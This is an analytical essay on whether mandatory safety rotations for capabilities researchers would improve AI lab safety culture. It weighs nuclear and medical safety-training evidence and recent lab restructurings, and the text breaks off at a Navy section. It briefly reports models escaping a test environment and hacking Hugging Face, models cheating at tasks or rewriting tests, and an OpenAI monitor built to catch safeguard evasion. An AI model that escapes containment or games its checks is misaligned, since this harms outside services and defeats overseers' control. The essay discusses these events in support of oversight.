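# Does rotating capabilities researchers through mandatory safety duty improve safety culture at AI labs?

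## The proposal and what "safety culture" means

Under a mandatory safety rotation, an AI lab requires the researchers who make its models more capable to spend fixed periods on safety work and then return to their old jobs. For example, a lab might assign a researcher who tunes training runs to its safety team full time for three months. She hands her experiments to a colleague, learns the team's tools and does a share of its testing. Then she goes back to tuning, and after a few years she rotates again. The argument for rotation is that she returns with some useful skill and a sharper sense of what can go wrong, and passes part of this on to the people she works with.

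No AI lab is publicly known to run such a scheme, so the evidence has to come from fields that do something similar, such as the armed forces, aviation and nuclear power.

### The two groups of staff

Capabilities researchers are lab employees whose main job is to make models more capable, for example through better training methods, better data or greater scale. In a typical week, one might launch a dozen small training runs to compare how quickly models learn under different settings, remove a batch of bad data and argue for a change to the next large run.

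The safety team is the staff whose permanent job is safety work, which means finding, preventing or containing harmful model behaviour. Some do alignment research, which tries to make models pursue what their developers intend. Others run evaluations, such as testing whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network, or monitor models in use and respond to incidents. A week's work might include reading a few hundred suspicious transcripts, building a test that the model cannot easily recognise as one, and writing a memo that causes another team's launch to be delayed.

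The case for rotation starts from the fact that capabilities researchers make decisions that affect safety before the safety team sees anything. This is true wherever a lab draws the line between the two groups. For example, a training run may produce a model that has found a way to cheat at its tasks, and the person tuning the run decides whether to report this, patch it or carry on.

### Safety culture since Chernobyl

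The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The term caught on before anyone had settled its meaning. The group then defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance calls for. This definition covered only nuclear plants. By 2016 the agency had broadened it to protection and safety in general, and ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiological protection glossary, uses the broader version.

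Other industries had taken up the idea well before then, as IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei noted in his foreword to *INSAG-15* (2002). They never agreed on a definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, collects several, including an employers' federation's "the way we do things around here". For an AI lab, a workable definition is the shared values and habits that determine how the organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with other goals. The conflict matters because almost any lab will favour safety when doing so requires no sacrifice.

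The advisory group divided safety culture into a framework, which management sets up, and the response of individual staff to it. A rotation belongs to the framework because management can order one. The lab wants the rotation to produce researchers who stop and think when a result looks odd, but nobody can order that. The group warned that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically", and it expected every organisation that read its advice to reply that it already did all this. Mechanical compliance is commonly called box-ticking, which means meeting a requirement on paper without the learning or change that the requirement exists to produce. A researcher would be box-ticking if she sat through her three months of safety duty distracted by her old project.

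### How assessors measure it

Nobody can observe values directly, so assessors look for evidence of them. They can talk to staff at several levels. The IAEA group suggested finding out whether people follow procedures when quicker methods are available, whether they propose improvements themselves, and whether their peers respect a careful attitude. Assessors can also check records, which at a nuclear plant include the number and severity of significant events, the backlog of work orders and the time that safety systems spend out of action.

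Incident counts are hard to interpret because they depend on what people report. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly for fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Near-miss reports, which cover errors that did no harm, depend even more on staff being willing to report. The nuclear group counted it as a good sign when staff began to report errors that had no apparent consequences. If near-miss reports at a lab doubled after a rotation began, the count alone would not show whether staff were making more errors or reporting a larger share of them.

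The third method is to survey staff about safety climate, which is narrower than safety culture. Safety climate is what staff say about how much safety counts at work. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) traces the term to Zohar's 1980 work and stresses that it refers to shared perceptions at a particular moment. Researchers use climate as a measurable sign of the underlying culture, which changes more slowly. A typical questionnaire covers topics such as management's commitment to safety, work pressure and the quality of safety procedures.

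The 29 safety climate questionnaires that Beus and colleagues examined had between three and 69 items. Some asked about how dangerous the job was as well as how well the employer handled danger, and mixing the two inflated the apparent link between climate and past injuries. A lab could easily make the same mistake. After three months of safety testing, a researcher may well agree more strongly that AI models are dangerous without changing her view of how the lab treats safety.

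### How well climate scores predict accidents

The link between safety climate and accidents is usually measured as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no linear relation, and a negative value means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies from factories, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces. It found a correlation of −0.39 between groups of workers, but only −0.14 between individuals. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so climate accounts for about 15% of the differences in accidents between groups and about 2% of those between individuals.

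Part of this gap is statistical, since averaging over a group cancels out personal quirks. Part of it may be real, because people who share a view of what their employer wants tend to behave alike. Either way, one researcher's changed opinion predicts accidents poorly, and the stronger link appears only at the team level. A safety rotation would therefore have to change more people than the researcher who serves it.

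Christian and colleagues found that workers who knew more about safety also behaved more safely, with a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation between knowledge and accidents was only −0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. The accident figure is based on three samples and 461 people, so there could still be a real effect. The behaviour figure may be inflated, because studies of individuals in this field mostly rely on workers' accounts of their own conduct, and people who know the rules also know which answers look good.

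Many studies measured safety climate after the accidents it was supposed to explain, which leaves the direction of cause unclear. Beus and colleagues analysed the two orders of events separately at group level and found that climate predicted later injuries at −0.24, while past injuries predicted later climate at −0.29. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but it seems clear that accidents affect climate at least as strongly as climate predicts accidents. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer study periods. Its most dependable component as a predictor was whether staff believed that management was committed to safety (−0.30).

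All of this concerns injuries to workers, from slips and falls to accidents that keep people off work. An unsafe AI model would mostly harm people outside the lab, and the worst outcomes are too rare to correlate with climate scores. A rise in those scores after a rotation would be decent evidence that staff see their employer differently, but weak evidence that the lab's models had become safer.

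### What outsiders ask of labs

Outside assessors have begun to grade AI companies on culture, though mainly from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, three of which deal with culture. "Tone from the top" covers a clear commitment by the company to managing risk. "Risk culture" covers a pledge to build a risk culture, or components of one such as training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" covers whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to let staff raise breaches of the policy.

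| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
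| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on risk culture, the criterion closest to rotation. Nvidia scored highest for promising to make risk awareness part of engineers' and researchers' daily work, to interview engineering teams about early warning signs and to hold regular drills. Anthropic earned its 50% largely for compulsory security training, and xAI earned its score largely for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A written promise to rotate researchers would presumably score well on this scale, even if nobody learned anything from the rotation.

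Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, and that practice may be better or worse. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on governance and accountability, a category that includes reporting culture and the company's record with whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. xAI, second on culture in the table above, received an F, and the index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The two assessments measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence of a gap between xAI's written policy and its practice.

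The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) includes a measure (8.3) on promoting a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission says the chapter containing this measure concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the measure's examples: leaders set the tone, staff have enough independence and the right incentives to judge risks without bias, and people use the internal reporting channels and get answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds regular reminders about whistleblower protection and room to challenge decisions internally. None of these examples involves moving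 researchers into safety work, though a lab could offer a rotation as one way to meet the measure.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI prove to regulators that their risks stay below set limits, with safety culture as one kind of supporting evidence. This would give labs a strong motive to adopt practices that look like safety culture, even if they don't improve it, so it would be more important to know whether rotation works.

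### The argument in five premises

The case for a mandatory rotation depends on five claims.

1. **A stint builds skill.** In a few months the researcher learns enough to do safety work of some value, or to do her own job more safely afterwards. The weak link between knowledge and accidents is a reason not to take the second benefit for granted.

2. **A stint changes attitudes, and the change lasts and spreads.** She must still hold her new views a year later, under deadline pressure, among colleagues who may not share them. The group-level correlations suggest that the spreading matters as much as the lasting.

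3. **Compulsion does not spoil this.** People who volunteer for safety work probably care about it already. If volunteers come back more careful, the cause may be a selection effect, meaning a difference that comes from who took part and not from what the programme did. Conscripts might learn just as much, or they might resent the posting and tick the box.

4. **The safety team is not weakened.** Permanent staff have to train each newcomer, who leaves soon after becoming useful. She may also hesitate to criticise the group she is about to rejoin. The IAEA group wanted everyone at a plant to be dedicated to safety, and it also wanted large organisations to keep independent units that watch over safety and report to senior management. A rotation could serve the wider dedication at the expense of the independent unit.

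5. **The gain exceeds the cost.** The lab gives up months of work by some of its most expensive staff. The fair comparison is with other uses of the same money, such as hiring more permanent safety researchers, and a rotation that does some good could still lose to those.

Some of these claims matter more than others. A lab could accept a modest gain in skill if attitudes changed, because a researcher who contributed little during her three months might still halt a run that she would once have let continue. Damage to the safety team would be harder to accept, because the lab relies on that team to catch problems everyone else has missed.

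## What AI labs do now, and how rotation differs from it

A lab can involve its capabilities researchers in safety without moving any of them, in five ways that are easy to confuse with rotation. It can send them on a training day, halt some ordinary work until staff have fixed a safety problem, or put researchers on call for alerts. It can also add a standing safety task to their normal jobs, known as collateral duty, or merge its safety staff into the research teams.

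A researcher who tunes training runs might spend a staff training day hearing a talk about models that cheat in tests and taking a quiz, then return to her usual work the next morning. During a pause, her run stops, and she waits or helps with repairs until managers let it restart. If she is on call, she might carry a pager one week in six and tune runs as usual until it goes off. If she has a collateral duty, she might check her team's experiments for hazards every Friday afternoon for as long as she stays in the job. If the lab merges its safety and capabilities groups, she may sit beside a safety researcher, but her own work need not change.

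| Arrangement | Who does the safety work | For how long | Who judges it | Who is responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The capabilities researcher, full time | Months | The head of the safety team | The safety team |
| Training day | Nobody; staff only learn about it | Hours | An instructor | The same people as before |
| Pause | Whoever can fix the problem | Days or weeks | The managers who decide on restarting | The same teams as before |
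| On-call duty | Whoever is on the roster | Minutes or hours per alert | Whoever reviews the incident | The team that runs the system |
| Collateral duty | The researcher, beside her normal job | A few hours a week, indefinitely | Usually her research manager | The researcher, until someone replaces her |
| Merger | Safety staff, under a research executive | Permanently | The research executive | The merged organisation |

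These are typical forms, and a lab could combine them. Anthropic, for example, could run a rotation as well as its compulsory security training, which is a training day. Who judges the work matters a good deal in practice. A researcher with a collateral duty still answers to a manager who wants the next model finished, while a researcher on rotation answers to the head of safety until she goes back.

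### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. In August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that level. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause that followed as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

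The pause applied to only part of the lab's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Meanwhile, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weak points and monitored more of the lab's work.

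OpenAI has not said who did all this. The company refers to substantial engineering work, which suggests security and infrastructure engineers more than the people who tune training runs. A capabilities researcher whose run had stopped could have helped or moved to a smaller experiment.

A pause also differs from a rotation in what ends it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of fixed length, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On that view, a pause should last until the safeguards are ready. A rotation ends after a set number of months, whether or not the safeguards are ready, and another researcher's begins.

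### OpenAI's paging rule

In the same announcement, OpenAI described a new alert system that does give research teams a safety task. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, or fragment of text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine what the model did with its tools, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

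If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

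This is on-call duty rather than rotation, because the researchers keep their normal jobs. Google makes a similar distinction in software reliability, where engineers take on-call shifts and developers join the reliability teams for months under a separate programme.

The best feature of OpenAI's rule is that anyone who wants a run to continue has to show that the alarm is false, and the run is paused if they can't. However, the pause still depends on a person acting, and OpenAI has not said which team decides if the three disagree. The two half-hours could also add up to an hour between the first flag and the pause, which is a long time if a model has already broken into something.

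It is also unclear how many capabilities researchers get paged. OpenAI lists the safety teams separately, so "research" probably means the people whose run triggered the alert. OpenAI has not said whether these researchers take turns or how often alerts come.

### Merging safety into research at OpenAI

A month before the pause, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving after two years in the role. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that WIRED saw that the demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI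 was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals.

Chen has a point about speed, since a safety team that sees a model only at the end has less time to test it when releases come closer together. But the reorganisation changed who reports to whom without requiring any capabilities researcher to run an evaluation or read a suspicious transcript.

The executive in charge of safety now also has to deliver research, which could make her more reluctant to delay a launch. But Glaese came from alignment, so the merger may have given a safety specialist more say over research. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger.

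Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 the company broke up a group it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The seven employees went to other teams. They may have taken useful habits with them, but they had no team to return to. A rotation instead sends people from the rest of the lab into a safety team that continues to exist after they leave.

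### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) summarised the report for the technology news site The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin thought no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

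OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's denial on 18 August.

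Both accounts say that senior people divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters most for dangers that involve more than one subject. Suppose a model knows too little biology to help with a weapon but is good enough at hacking to steal the missing data from a laboratory. The biology lead might approve it because its biology is weak, while the cybersecurity lead might consider only the damage it could do to computers. If OpenAI's account is right, it would be Jain's job to notice the combination, but if the team no longer exists, it is less clear whose job it would be.

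Turnover in these posts was also high. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three departures besides Heidecke's: Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. When responsibility rests with named individuals, each departure leaves a gap until a successor has learned the job.

### "Everyone's job" at xAI

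xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, went furthest in spreading responsibility, at least in what Musk said. In February 2026, Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a report for The Verge, quoted two former employees who had asked for anonymity. One said that the company had let its safety team go and that little review of its models remained beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The other said that engineers released changes immediately and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Musk had published a new organisation chart with four main areas, none of them safety.

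The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that he posted some of these quotes on X without comment, and that Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". Musk added that safety at xAI was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said that Tesla and SpaceX, which he also runs, had no safety teams and made the safest car and the safest rocket.

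Those examples don't help Musk much because, as thezvi points out, Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has people who work on flight safety and mission assurance. Musk also didn't answer the complaint about unreviewed releases. That complaint comes from anonymous people who had left the company, so it deserves some caution, though the lack of a safety team on Musk's own chart supports part of it.

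Of the arrangements in the table, Musk's approach is closest to a collateral duty that everyone holds. But a normal collateral duty, such as the Friday check of a team's experiments, has a defined task and a person who must do it. Musk named no task, set aside no hours and did not say who would notice if the work went undone.

Sharing responsibility for safety also requires that staff can act on it without being punished. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. If this is true, xAI fired an employee for treating safety as his responsibility.

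### Specialist teams at Google and Anthropic

Google moved its responsible AI specialists closer to its model builders, then away from them. In 2024, it transferred Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI lab. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the company wanted these teams closer to where staff build and scale the models. In August 2026, news came that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs division. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September.

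Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says some members feared for the independence of their research. They also expected to lose access to the Gemini developers' work on Google's main AI model, which would leave them knowing less about which questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to inform safety.

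Their fears show that distance from the researchers does not by itself make a safety team independent, because a lobbying division has its own reasons to prefer some findings to others. Whether a safety team needs independence, and from whom, is a separate question from where capabilities researchers spend their time. Google's move gave those researchers no new safety duty, and it may have reduced their everyday contact with people who work on safety.

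Anthropic describes a permanent alignment team with two main jobs: developing methods, environments and datasets for training its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and testing the models and managing the risks of unexpected behaviour. The team's specialists therefore help build Claude as well as check it. Separate teams probe the limits of what AI systems can do, study how language models work internally and research their effects on society. In describing these teams, Anthropic does not mention a rotation for capabilities researchers.

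### Shared duty or nobody's duty

The main argument for sharing responsibility is that the people who run a training job usually encounter a problem before the safety team does and can stop it soonest. Google's 2024 move fits this reasoning, and the staff who asked to stay in DeepMind two years later seem to have agreed with it.

A separate safety department can also be powerless. Musk's remark about fake departments is unfair to many safety teams, but it applies to any team whose warnings managers can ignore without giving a reason. A subtler danger is that if specialists are responsible for safety, everyone else may stop thinking about it.

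The opposing argument is that people neglect a duty everyone shares, because each researcher can assume that a colleague has checked the run. No manager asks a researcher why she skipped the check, and no one in particular has to explain an accident afterward. If her deadline is tomorrow and the check would take all afternoon, she has an obvious reason to leave it to somebody else.

xAI looks like a clear case of this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the former employees said that Musk regarded safety as censorship and was trying to make the model "more unhinged". If so, a conventional safety department might not have done much better under him. The trouble could have been what the leadership wanted, with the missing team as a symptom.

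thezvi accepts that everyone should own part of the safety work and argues that a lab needs a dedicated team anyway. He compares safety with security, compliance and documentation, which are also everyone's job in a sense. The nuclear advisers who defined safety culture also wanted both. This seems right. The two arrangements fail in different ways, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

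Sharing responsibility probably also works better when the duty is specific. Under OpenAI's paging rule, three teams share responsibility, so each might wait for the others. But they know which event to respond to and how long they have, and if they are still unsure, they are supposed to stop the run. An engineer about to release a change gets no such guidance from being told "everyone's job is safety."

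Rotation is an attempt to get the benefits of both. The lab keeps its permanent safety specialists and sends capabilities researchers through their team, so that fewer people regard safety as another department's problem. This only works if the lab has a safety team, so xAI could not do it if the former employees are right that it has none.

### Which arrangements give researchers safety experience

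A training day gives a capabilities researcher information but no practice, and a pause gives her practice only if she joins the repairs. Merging the safety and capabilities teams guarantees neither, though it could help. She may learn more from talking with a safety researcher who sits in on her planning meetings for two years than from a short rotation. But this depends on who works together, which a change in reporting lines doesn't determine.

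A collateral duty can provide real experience if the lab reserves time for it. Four hours every Friday comes to about 200 hours over a working year. At xAI, where the duty has no set hours, a busy engineer could easily spend no time on it.

Among these cases, only OpenAI's paging rule clearly calls on research teams to do safety work. A researcher who handled one alert a week and spent the full half hour on each would do 26 hours of this work a year, nearly all of it deciding under pressure whether an alarm is false. A three-month rotation at 40 hours a week would give her about 520 hours, with time for slower work such as building an evaluation or following one incident until she understands its cause.

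## Whether a short stint builds real safety skill

A three-month stint gives a researcher 520 hours, and whether that is enough depends on what they are supposed to learn. The first premise covers at least three skills, which probably take very different amounts of time to learn.

The easiest skill for a capabilities researcher to gain in a short stint is spotting hazards in her own work. When the score on one of her training runs jumps overnight, she is more likely to read some of the new outputs before reporting a success if she has spent weeks reading transcripts of models that cheat at their tasks. This skill depends mostly on having seen enough examples. A safety team collects failures from across the lab, so she could see more of them in a few weeks there than in years of tuning runs.

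Safety research is harder, though a capabilities researcher already knows how to run experiments on large models, and much safety research consists of such experiments. She is less likely to know which questions are worth asking or which earlier answers turned out to be wrong. For example, she might build a test for deception within a month without noticing that the model can recognise it as a test. With a good supervisor, she could perhaps finish one modest project in three to six months.

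The third skill is judging whether a model is safe to train further or release. A rotating researcher would have to weigh incomplete test results and guess what the tests missed. People usually learn this judgement by making many decisions and seeing how they turn out. A three-month stint might include one or two releases, and if they go well, she can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the models were harmless anyway. She could learn how the safety team reaches its decisions, but learning to make them well probably takes years.

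These times are rough estimates. Research on other kinds of training gives some idea of how far to trust them.

### Learning a teammate's job

Psychologists have studied cross-training, a miniature version of rotation in which team members learn one another's jobs. In the mildest form, positional clarification, someone explains a teammate's job to the trainee. In positional modelling, the trainee watches the teammate work. In positional rotation, she does the job herself for a while.

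Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues gave 40 three-person teams a simulated radar task and found that positional rotation was an effective way to cross-train them (*The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, 1998). The study followed up earlier research in which cross-training had improved team performance.

In a later paper, *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, Marks, Sabella and colleagues studied how the benefit arises. They ran two experiments using computer simulations, one with 45 teams and one with 49. In both, cross-training gave teammates a more similar understanding of how the team worked together. Coordination helped explain the link between this shared understanding and performance. The idea is that if you know what your colleague is about to need, you can have it ready before she asks.

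These are small experiments on simple tasks, and the participants were not always professionals. Sabella's dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, tested clarification and modelling with 135 psychology undergraduates in teams of three. He assigned them at random, which rules out a selection effect, but undergraduates using a simulator are very different from engineers at an AI lab.

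Not every experiment found a benefit. In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor expected rotation and clarification to improve team performance more than training people in their own roles alone, but neither did. She suggested that the trainees might have had too much information to absorb, or that the training was too weak. The second explanation fits her finding that cross-training did not significantly improve people's knowledge of their teammates' jobs. If a rotation doesn't teach that, it is unlikely to improve anything that depends on it. Cross-training did affect transactive memory, roughly a team's sense of who knows what.

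Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007), in *Testing Three Team Training Strategies In Intact Teams*, pooled the research on cross-training and two other methods. One teaches teams to adapt how they coordinate and to get by with less communication. The other guides teams in reviewing and correcting their own performance. Overall, team training had a significant but small-to-moderate effect on performance. Training in coordination and adaptation contributed more to that effect than cross-training or guided self-correction.

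This research suggests that after a safety stint, a researcher should better understand what the safety team needs from her, which is not quite any of the three skills. She might save intermediate versions of a model so that evaluators can find when an unwanted behavior appeared, or warn them about a change in the training data before they spend a week testing the wrong version. This understanding is useful, but she may not need three months to gain it, since a week of watching the evaluators work might teach her much of it.

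### Hands-on training and accidents

Research on workplace safety training is more relevant to spotting hazards. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies covering 20,991 people and ranked training methods by how actively trainees took part. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging, followed by programmed instruction and feedback, then hands-on practice and behavioural modelling. In behavioural modelling, trainees watch someone do a task properly and then practise it themselves.

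*Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, a 2022 paper, summarises findings on safety training methods. Workers learned more from the more engaging methods, and accidents, illnesses and injuries fell. All the methods meaningfully improved behaviour. The most engaging were about three times as effective as the least engaging, although the results for safe behaviour on the job were mixed.

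This is encouraging for rotation, since a stint can consist almost entirely of practice. It also suggests that a lab could waste a three-month stint by having the researcher spend it reading policy documents and sitting in on meetings, which is passive training, like reading a pamphlet, no matter how long it lasts.

However, the 95 studies were quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign people to training at random. Employers who pay for hands-on training may also buy better equipment or employ more careful supervisors. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues considered only randomised trials in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (2012), and 22 met their criteria. They found strong evidence that training changes how workers behave but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, symptoms or illness. They recommended that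 employers keep training their staff but warned them not to expect large effects on health.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Accidents are rare, so a trial big enough to detect a change in behaviour may be far too small to detect a change in injuries. The larger review had more data but less protection against bias. Hands-on training probably prevents some accidents, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

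A third review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), separated training in practical skills from attempts to change attitudes, and evaluated only two high-quality studies of skills training. In one, Swedish telephone repair workers had fewer accidents over a two-year follow-up. In the other, young and inexperienced workers learned to use case cutters safely, but the modest fall in cuts was not statistically significant. The review found limited evidence of no effect in the short term and a moderate effect in the medium term.

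Learning to handle a case cutter also differs from learning to notice trouble in a training run. The danger of a blade is obvious and constant, and an instructor can demonstrate the right grip. Some hazards in AI development are becoming similarly familiar, such as a model that rewrites a test so that its broken code passes. A stint should prepare researchers well for these. Practice on old failures may help less if the next model fails in a way that nobody on the safety team has seen.

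### What doctors learn from safety courses

Most workplace safety training teaches people to protect themselves. Doctors are a closer match for AI researchers because, like them, doctors are highly trained specialists whose mistakes mainly hurt other people. Since about 2000, medical schools and hospitals have published dozens of courses on patient safety, which teach skills such as tracing an error to its causes and reporting it.

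*Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees* (Wong, Etchells and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 41 of these courses, for medical students, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) or both. Most of the evaluated courses improved knowledge. Thirteen courses led to local changes in how staff delivered care, and seven (17% of the total) significantly improved the processes they targeted. Only 27 of the 41 reports included any evaluation, so 17% is a little low. If all seven successes came from those 27, the rate among them was about a quarter.

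Kirkman, Sevdalis and colleagues (2015), in *The outcomes of recent patient safety education interventions for trainee physicians*, covered research from 2009 onward and found 26 more studies. They graded the results on a scale that is useful for any training scheme. The lowest level is whether learners liked the course, followed by changes in attitudes, then in knowledge and skills, then in behaviour, then in how the organisation works. The highest level is benefit to patients.

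Learners liked most of the courses and left them with better knowledge, skills and attitudes. Some courses also changed behaviour, mainly by getting doctors to take part in projects to improve care. None of the 26 studies showed a benefit to patients.

More than ten years of safety teaching produced plenty of evidence of learning but almost none that the learning made anyone safer. Patients may still have benefited, since half of the evaluated courses in the 2010 review had 41 participants or fewer, and one small class of junior doctors is unlikely to change a hospital's death rate. An AI lab that surveyed its researchers after each stint would probably get similarly favorable results on the lower levels of evaluation.

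One of the 26 studies, a 2010 report from a US hospital programme, evaluated something close to a rotation. It covered a four-week posting for 26 third-year internal medicine residents and compared them before and after, without a control group. Much of the posting consisted of study, through interactive online modules, set reading and assignments, and it ended with the residents presenting a proposal for improving care. A researcher on a safety rotation at an AI lab could likewise spend much of it studying and produce a plan that nobody carries out.

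Most of the other courses were much shorter, some lasting only an hour or two, so they provide little evidence of what a full stint could do. In one of the largest, 1,169 junior doctors in the UK discussed incidents from their own practice in monthly one-hour sessions from January to July 2011. A lab could copy this format without rotating researchers.

There is some evidence that people retain what they learn for a while. *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students* (2011) covered seven studies, three of which tested students' knowledge again later. Knowledge was still higher in all three, while skills held up fully in two and partly in the third. All seven studies relied on questionnaires their researchers had written themselves, so it is hard to know how demanding the tests were. In its note on *The outcomes of recent patient safety education interventions for trainee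 physicians*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality considers it unclear whether the benefits last.

Both of the larger reviews found that success depended on the hospital as well as the course. Courses needed enough teachers who knew the subject, and they had to compete with trainees' other duties. Wong and colleagues add that some participants noticed that their own hospital's practice differed from what the course taught. A capabilities researcher might likewise learn during her stint to investigate every strange result, then return to a team that investigates only those that lower the score.

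### Breadth against depth in the US Navy

The US Navy has moved officers between jobs for more than a century, and many of them think the practice leaves them with too little skill in any one job. Surface warfare officers, who run the Navy's surface ships, train in ship-driving, engineering and combat systems, and on several types of ship. This broad training dates from 1899, when Congress made engineering officers join the same career path as other officers.

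In 2017, collisions involving two Navy ships killed 17 sailors. The Navy's own reviews found that problems with officers' training and career paths had contributed. Congress then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor of the federal government, for an assessment.

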